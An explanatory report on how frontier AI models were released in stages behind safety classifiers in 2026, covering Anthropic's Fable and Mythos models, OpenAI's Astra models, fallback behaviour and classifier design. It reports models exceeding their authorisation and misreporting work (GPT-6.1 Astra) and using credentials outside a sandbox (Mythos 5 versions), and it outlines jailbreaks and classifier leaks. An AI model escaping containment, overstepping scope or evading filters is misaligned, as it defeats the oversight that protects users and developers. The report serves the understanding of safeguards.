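# Staged release of frontier AI models and the testing of their safety filters

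## Why capable models are released in stages and behind filters

Some AI developers release their most capable models in stages, first to vetted partners and later to the public, and put automated filters between the public version and its users. The filters block requests in areas where the model could help someone do serious harm. They also block some harmless requests, and how many they block affects how users receive the model.

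In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted to sell the general public a new model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. This posed a problem because the same skill that helps a hospital's security team repair its software can help a criminal break in. In April Anthropic had given an earlier model with this skill, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, according to its launch announcement, it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than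 three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

Other developers also restrict access, though not always by choice. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol in late June only to customers the US administration had approved. OpenAI did this at the administration's request but objected to such a process as a long-term default. In November, OpenAI again began with a small number of approved customers when it released the cybersecurity model GPT-6 Cyber, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

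### The basic terms

A model class is a group of models at a similar level of capability, which a developer may sell under several names and with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong to the Mythos class and share one underlying model. Their November 2026 successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, belong to the same class, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they also share one underlying model with each other.

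In a staged release, a developer opens a model to successively wider groups of users and sets conditions for each step. Anthropic made wider release of Mythos-level capabilities conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and in June it judged that it had them.

Knowledge or work is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Searching for software flaws is one example, and medicine has others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers first had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

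A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate automated system that scans requests or responses and blocks those it classifies as falling in a forbidden area. If a user asks Fable 5 to build a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), the classifier is meant to stop the model from responding.

Fallback means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, any request its filters blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user was told about the switch.

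A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to stop. Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes this as a minor bypass because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic made this comparison itself while trying to get the model back on the market after a government order.

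### Filters, trained refusals and monitoring

A filter is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that checks the model's inputs and outputs. When it fires, it blocks the exchange, whatever the main model would have answered. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, but those refusals are answers from the model itself. Because the filter is separate, a developer can retrain, relax or remove it without changing the model, which is how Anthropic can sell one model under two names.

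Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards of an earlier model, describes the tradeoff between filtering conversations as they happen and monitoring them afterward. A filter has to be fast and use little compute, since it runs on every exchange while the user waits. A system that monitors stored conversations has no such limits and can be more accurate, but it cannot intervene during a conversation. It can reveal bypasses that the filter missed and how often the filter stopped legitimate work.

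Some attacks can be detected only in this slower way, because an attacker may spread a task over many requests that each look innocent on their own. This is one reason Anthropic requires that it be able to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. It announced this condition together with Fable 5 and has since begun to loosen it for some business customers.

Anthropic calls the combination of these layers defence in depth. Each layer sometimes fails, but the hope is that they seldom fail together. Their mistakes affect ordinary users differently. A user may never notice that a monitoring system has wrongly marked their conversation as suspicious, but a filter that makes the same mistake interrupts their work immediately.

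### The four outcomes of a filter's decision

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either stops it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes.

| | Filter stops the request | Filter lets the request pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | False positive: a patient asks what a blood test result means and gets the weaker model | Correct pass: a programmer asks for help with a web page and gets it |
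| **Harmful request** | Correct stop: an attacker asks for a working exploit and does not get it | False negative: an attacker disguises the same request and gets the exploit |

A false positive, then, is a harmless request that the filter stops, and a false negative is a harmful request that the filter lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter stops:

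false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + correct passes)

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and blocks 200 of the harmless requests and 95 of the harmful ones. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, which is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, which is 5 out of 100, or 5%.

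The fallback rate is the share of all requests that go to the weaker model, whether the filter was right or wrong. In this invented case it is 295 out of 10,100, or about 2.9%. Developers may also count it by session or by task. Anthropic gave a per-session rate when it announced that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how many of those stops were mistakes.

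To use the table, someone must first sort the requests into harmful and harmless, which is the hard part with dual-use work. A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a pathogen has a legitimate purpose, but someone who wants a weapon could ask the same question. Anthropic wants its biology filter to stop such questions, and it counts a "false positive" only when the filter fires on content outside the area it is supposed to cover. Under that definition, the filter was correct to stop the researcher's question. The definition used here depends on whether the request was in fact harmless, so it counts the same block as a false positive. Both definitions are coherent, but they can give very different numbers of false positives for the same filter.

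Nor can a developer simply demand that both kinds of error disappear. Where harmful and harmless requests look alike, a stricter filter catches more of both. Anthropic chose strictness for Fable 5 and deliberately blocked a band of requests that it knew were probably benign, a practice it calls a safety margin. (How a developer trains a filter and sets its boundary is the subject of a later section.)

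### GPT-2 and the withholding of weights

Staged release is older than these filters. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that make up a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the weights for fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company instead published a much smaller version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

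OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 results. It expected that delaying the full release would limit how many organisations did so at first, and give others time to discuss the implications of such systems. In May 2019 it called the plan "staged release", published a version with 345 million parameters, and shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It released the full model in November.

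By then, one partner, Cornell University, had run a survey in which people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little danger. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Even if there was no misuse, it is hard to tell whether the staged release helped or GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

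OpenAI staged its release by model size. Once a version was out, anyone could download it, and OpenAI could neither put a filter in front of it nor take it back, so its only control was to withhold the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the time between stages as a chance to research potential harms and watch what malicious users do. It also gives a case in which a leak cut this time short. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

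A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers, or on those of its cloud partners, controls the system that every request passes through. It can therefore give different people different versions of the model, check what they ask, and change the rules overnight. The staged releases of 2026 and the filters both depend on this arrangement.

### Claude Opus 4 and its narrow filters

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with filters that ran on conversations in real time. The baseline protections for its earlier models had relied on training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added the filters as a precaution. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, so the company could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need more protection, though it had not established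 this.

At first, Anthropic's new measures covered only biological weapons. Their main purpose was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which reliably give an attacker access to a whole field of forbidden knowledge. Anthropic's biosecurity advisers had told it that the danger lay mostly in help with long processes that require repeated interactions, and much less in single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic said the measures did not aim to withhold, for example, the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although they might do so incidentally.

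The company called false positives inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The few organisations whose legitimate work overlapped with the forbidden area could, after vetting, receive exemptions from some of the filters, under continued monitoring. Most of the measures used in 2026 were therefore already in place a year earlier, on a small scale and for a subject that hardly any customers raised.

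### From rare topics to everyday work

Fable 5 extended the filters to subjects that customers routinely raise. In cybersecurity, they covered exploiting software flaws, other offensive work, and ambiguous tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities, which programmers do to make their own products safer. In biology and chemistry, they covered most requests. A third filter covered distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

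Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting a narrow filter in biology. First, it had become more worried about well-resourced attackers, whereas its earlier measures had mainly concerned people with basic technical training. Second, the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Without being trained for the task, they did better than sophisticated models built specifically for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test is limited evidence for this concern because, as Anthropic noted, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

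The company also admitted that it wanted to release Fable 5 sooner. It estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have taken weeks or months longer, so it launched with almost all biology queries blocked to give people in other fields immediate access. This also blocked people who had nothing to do with weapons or research, such as a user who wanted to understand a symptom or a student learning about cells. Programmers faced a similar problem after the Amazon report, when Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

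A filter that wrongly blocks some harmless requests affects few people if it covers a rare subject, but blocking the same share of harmless requests in coding or health affects a large part of the customers. Many of them pay for the model specifically for help with that work.

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. The September 2026 update, announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*, let all users search for software vulnerabilities but still blocked them from writing exploits. The filters also still block some ordinary professional work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research and penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weak points. A security tester or biologist who wants the full model for such tasks has to apply for Mythos.

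## How access widens from vetted partners to the public

In April 2026 about 50 organisations could use a Mythos-class model. By November the general public could use one with safety filters, and independent security researchers could apply for one with some of the cybersecurity filters relaxed. Anthropic widened access in steps, and at each step it decided who could use the model, which requests the filters would block, and what it wanted to know before going further.

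### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave access to companies whose software much of the world runs on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported on 7 April that these firms would use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their cyber defences. The partners used the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own code.

A developer that filters requests has to judge each one while knowing little about the sender. If it vets partners instead, it can judge each organisation once, in advance, and then answer questions that would look alarming from a stranger. A security team, for instance, often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. But vetting is slow and reaches few people. For example, a small hospital runs much the same software as a large one but was unlikely to be among the first 50 partners.

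On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Repairing the flaws takes longer than finding them. The new members came from more than fifteen countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

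Each new partner had to meet security criteria set by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). This makes sense if the worry is theft, since anyone who breaks into a partner's systems might be able to use the partner's access to the model.

### The condition for a public version

Anthropic set a different kind of condition for a public release, requiring that its safeguards reliably prevent misuse. When the company restated this condition in June, it specified no test or maximum failure rate, so it had considerable room to decide when it had met the condition.

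The less capable Opus models seem to have been an intermediate step. Claude Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cybersecurity requests. By June, one of Anthropic's outside partners was comparing Fable 5's cyber safeguards with those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic described Fable 5's filters as an extension of its earlier work, with wider coverage. Trying a new filter on a weaker model first is sensible because an attacker who gets past it has the help of a less skilled hacking model, while the developer still learns how people try to get around the filter and which harmless requests it blocks.

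In the month before the June launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It then cited test results as evidence that the safeguards were ready. Outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The partner that compared the models found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

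However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic disclosed this and launched the model anyway. It argued that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. This standard is weaker than "reliably prevent misuse" suggests to an ordinary reader. It may still be the right one, but it depends as much on monitoring as on the filters.

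### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June everyone who had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much and which Anthropic expected to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. Mythos 5 still had some filters, and Anthropic chose which ones to remove according to the user's profession. Glasswing partners received it without the cybersecurity filters but with the others still on. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters and keep the cybersecurity ones.

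Anthropic had considered other designs. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that Diane Penn, the company's head of product management, told Wired the pairing had emerged as the most viable approach, though not perfect for every use. The pairing is attractive because most of the public loses very little. Most sessions never trigger a filter, and in those, according to Anthropic, the public version performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

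The later 5.2 versions give a rough measure of the difference on one kind of work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks done by typing commands, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap would be far larger for someone who works entirely in a filtered area. Safeguards also complicate comparisons between companies' models. When OpenAI compared one of its models with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to its fallback model, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

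### The updates from August to November

Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic widened access to Mythos and narrowed the filters on Fable. A government order had taken both models offline for part of June. On 21 August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, and would soon be in its partners' security tools. It also launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

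Developers can also widen access by putting the model inside a product. Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws it found. The customer uses the model through a fixed set of tasks, which are harder to turn into an attack than an open conversation. An attacker could still misuse the product by scanning someone else's code for flaws to exploit.

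In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that the company expected 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. Axios linked the change to a complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

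Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. It also began to use different fallback models for different subjects. Help Net Security reports that blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. A biologist whose request is blocked therefore loses less capability than before, even if the filter is no more accurate.

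In the same release, Anthropic let all Enterprise plan customers use Mythos 5.2 to search their code through Claude Security, including customers outside its vetting programme for security work. Seven months earlier, it had restricted this class of model to about 50 partners.

### Who qualifies for trusted access

A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with some filters removed or relaxed. In June, Anthropic chose the organisations itself, in consultation with the US government, but said it also wanted a more systematic programme to which security organisations could apply. They can now do so through the Cyber Verification Program.

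The programme has three tiers, which Anthropic calls Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find their weaknesses.) According to an Anthropic help page, organisations that use its developer platform or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Customers on cheaper plans can apply for Defense Access, as can individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic adjusts the filters. People who use Claude through another company's coding tool can apply for the first two tiers if that tool supports the programme, but not for Specialized Access.

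Verification lifts only some of the cybersecurity filters. Cycode, a software security company that joined the programme, describes two categories of blocked activity. The first has little or no legitimate defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and Anthropic blocks it by default, even for verified users. The second is dual use, such as penetration testing or exploiting a vulnerability to confirm that it exists, and verified users can have those blocks relaxed.

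In June Anthropic planned to enrol a small number of researchers from life science organisations, whose work ranged from basic research to new treatments. It later opened applications to researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which covered Mythos 5.2 by November. This programme probably matters more to a biologist than the cyber programme does to a typical security team. Fable's remaining filters still let security teams search for flaws, but a research biologist without verification gets the weaker model for much of the working day.

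Vetted users still need monitoring, because an employee of a trusted company may misuse their access or a thief may steal an account. The 30-day retention rule helps with this, and Anthropic is also preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will automatically monitor prompts and responses that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already had an agreement that Anthropic would retain none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. These customers have relaxed filters, and Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for attacks spread over many requests. The company presumably considers them low-risk because it has vetted them, but for now it relies on vetting more heavily with them than with other customers.

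### Government testing before release

Governments take part in these decisions as testers and, in the United States, sometimes as gatekeepers. Anthropic had worked with US government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years when President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release.

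The June suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to deepen this cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, tested both the original safeguards and the new filter that Anthropic had trained in response to the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners at home and abroad. In effect, the government had added a release stage that required its approval.

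On 30 June Anthropic made four commitments. In the one most important for staged release, it promised to give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. Access to both lets evaluators test how much harm a model could do if its filters failed and how hard it is to make them fail. A developer needs to know both to release a dangerous model behind filters.

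Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Its third commitment was to provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security, and its last was to work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. None of these commitments sets a minimum testing period or covers what happens if the evaluators find a serious problem and Anthropic disagrees with them.

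The government's side of the arrangement is harder to examine. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades, but she objects to the White House's plan to keep the framework secret. She argues that in the two months after the order, the government relied on informal pressure, without published criteria or defined timelines. During that time, the government kept Anthropic's models off the market for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved organisations for two weeks.

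One objection to publishing the criteria is that it would help adversaries learn what the government looks for. De Mooy answers by pointing to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. The logic seems right to me, but AI capabilities are much harder to state as a number than key length, and a vague published threshold would leave officials with nearly as much discretion as they have now.

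In its June statement, Anthropic similarly called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and for a durable, transparent process for government involvement in releases. Developers have a practical interest in transparency because they can't plan a staged release well if one of its conditions is secret.

Outside testers also include non-government groups. Before the November release of the 5.2 models, the UK AISI, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested the underlying model.

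### Staging for computing capacity

Anthropic limited some access to Fable 5 because of computing capacity rather than safety. Large models need a lot of computing power, and the company expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. Developers who paid for each use through its programming interface (API) had full access from 9 June, as did companies on Enterprise plans that charge by consumption. Subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit, were to have Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June. After that, they would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include the model in their plans as standard.

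When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic again rationed it. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on the model through 7 July, and after that they needed credits to use it.

These stages are separate from the safety stages, though the two are easy to confuse because both leave some customers waiting for a model that others already have. A subscriber who bought credits in July got the same Fable 5, with the same filters, as everyone else. Credits could not remove the cybersecurity filters, because that required Anthropic's approval. A company can lift a capacity limit once it has more computers, but it should lift a safety limit only when it has better evidence about the safeguards or the user.

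### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI faced the same problem in September with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for sorting models by risk. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for the launch.

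*Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report from Стандарт, describes how OpenAI began the rollout with a limited number of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing a working exploit to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI planned to relax these limits gradually for vetted specialists through a programme called Daybreak, so that they could confirm vulnerabilities, analyse malware and develop ways to detect attacks.

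This is close to Anthropic's design, with filters for the public and a way for vetted users to bypass some of them. The main difference for an ordinary user is that Fable passes a blocked request to a weaker model, which may still give a useful answer, while Astra declines the task. OpenAI also started with a single model name for both groups, though it added GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers in November.

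Later in September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to the user. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that persists past obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are restrictions it should respect.

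A filter for dangerous requests does little to stop a model from exceeding its authority, because the model may do so while carrying out a harmless request. Vetting users doesn't help much either, so OpenAI had good reason to hold the model back rather than give it to trusted partners first.

In November Anthropic reported tests of related behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios, run in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement between versions, but most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the models would do this in normal work. Anthropic also cautions that the 5.2 models more often suspected that they were being evaluated than its other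 recent models did, which makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, this time giving paying subscribers and developers access on the first day. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also its first public model rated High for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company added filters for certain cybersecurity requests and said it was working to expand Daybreak, according to the Romanian report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The high risk ratings did not by themselves slow the rollout, and OpenAI relied instead on stronger filters and monitoring.

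The next day OpenAI described the process behind such decisions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In the second stage, employees use the model for practical work, and OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools. Outside customers get access only in the third stage.

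The reasoning is that OpenAI knows least about a new model's behaviour during training, so it relies most on isolation and monitoring at that stage. As the model gains wider access, isolation becomes less practical, and the company has to rely more on the model's conduct and controls in the surrounding system. It now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These are internal checks, so their strength depends on whether the company will accept a delay when a review goes badly, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it will.

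Some models may never be released to the public. Exame (2026) recounts an Axios report of 24 November in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models that were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control in internal tests. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but, as Anthropic pointed out, it would not remove the risks of having such models.

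### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google also started with a restricted group. On 30 September it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026).

By mid-November developers could buy access to a different model of the same generation, Gemini 4 Carbon. It scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of capabilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and its API price at launch was lower. Carbon's release did not open Argon to the public. A developer can withhold its strongest model and still sell a very capable one, so the company and its customers lose less during the wait.

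### The stages compared

| Date and model | Users | Filters and other controls | Condition for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 Glasswing partners | Access for selected partners only | Selection by Anthropic |
| 2 June: Glasswing expansion | About 150 more organisations | Access for selected partners only | Each partner meets Anthropic's security criteria |
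| 9 June: Claude Fable 5 | General public | Filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic judges the safeguards strong enough |
| 9 June: Claude Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users, with selected biologists to follow | Cybersecurity filters lifted for cyber defenders; biology and chemistry filters lifted for biologists | Vetting by Anthropic, in consultation with the US government |
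| September: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Public for Fable, vetted partners for Mythos | Fewer interventions on Fable | Vetting for Mythos |
| November: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Public for Fable, verified users for Mythos, Enterprise customers through Claude Security | Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research | Verification for direct use of Mythos |
| September: GPT-6 Astra | A limited number of organisations, then paying subscribers and developers | Refusal of advanced cyber tasks, with fewer limits planned for Daybreak users | Stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level |
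| September: GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Held back by OpenAI | Not met: staying within scope and reporting work properly |
| November: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying subscribers and developers from the first day | Additional cyber filters and wider monitoring | OpenAI's safety review |
| September: Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group | Withheld from the public | Google cited safety concerns |

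## How a filter decides and where its boundary is set

The main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a set of classifiers. A classifier gives each request a score, and the system compares that score with a threshold. Anthropic's scoring method and choice of threshold determine which harmless requests the system flags by mistake.

### One request through the filter

According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page for users of the chat applications, the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, memory, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. For example, if a programmer uploads a file from a web shop and asks Fable 5 why the login page crashes, an old comment in the code about an attack on that page might trigger a block.

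The classifier computes a score from this text, and the more harmful the exchange looks, the higher the score. If the score stays below the threshold, the model answers and the programmer never notices the filter. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the exchange.

In the design described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier checks the prompt and a second checks the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. The filter can't wait for the full answer because people who use chat and coding tools expect to see the text while the model is still writing.

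This creates a risk that the filter reacts too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 answers produced by attacks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. They then cut the answers where the classifier would have stopped them and had a language model judge the part a user would have seen. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, that part already contained harmful information.

The software around a classifier can also fail. During an earlier test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers discovered the error.

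### Fallback in the chat application and the programming interface

What happens after a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In the chat applications, fallback is on by default. The system reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name.

The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may not help, because the text that triggered the filter is still in the conversation. Users can turn off the automatic switch. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

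For companies that build their own products on Claude through the programming interface, fallback is off unless they set it up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a blocked request returns a normal response rather than an error. The response lists "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually names a category, such as cyber or bio. Software that checks only for errors will miss the block and may show the user an empty answer.

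On the day Fable 5 launched, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that they had to ask for fallback in every request, because no setting covered a whole account. Retry buttons and sub-agents (helper programs that work on part of a larger task) often build their own requests, which can leave out the fallback option. The same filter with the same threshold could therefore give a chat user an answer from Opus but give a user of another company's product no answer.

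Fallback also depends on whether the user is already reading the answer when the filter stops Fable 5. If so, the weaker model continues from the text on the screen. If the developer asked for the whole answer at once, the system leaves out the unfinished part and the weaker model starts again.

After a fallback, the interface sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour, if fallback is enabled for them too. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would predictably stop again. A single false positive can therefore affect a long stretch of work. If the filter wrongly stops the programmer's first question about the login page, Opus may answer the next twenty as well.

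Some blocked requests never reach a weaker model. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning, so in the default setup those refusals stand. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal and has to try again. Opus also has its own filters, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of higher-risk requests that either fall back again or get no answer.

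At launch, according to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic did not charge customers for requests that the filter blocked before the model had written anything. By September it charged for such blocks in biology, in attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and in work on competing AI models, but still not in cybersecurity. The charge makes large-scale probing of the filters expensive. Anthropic applied it where its false-positive rates were lowest, which suggests that the cybersecurity filter still had a higher false-positive rate than the others.

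### How developers build a classifier

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content the classifier should block and the content it should allow. In their published example, on chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes describing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

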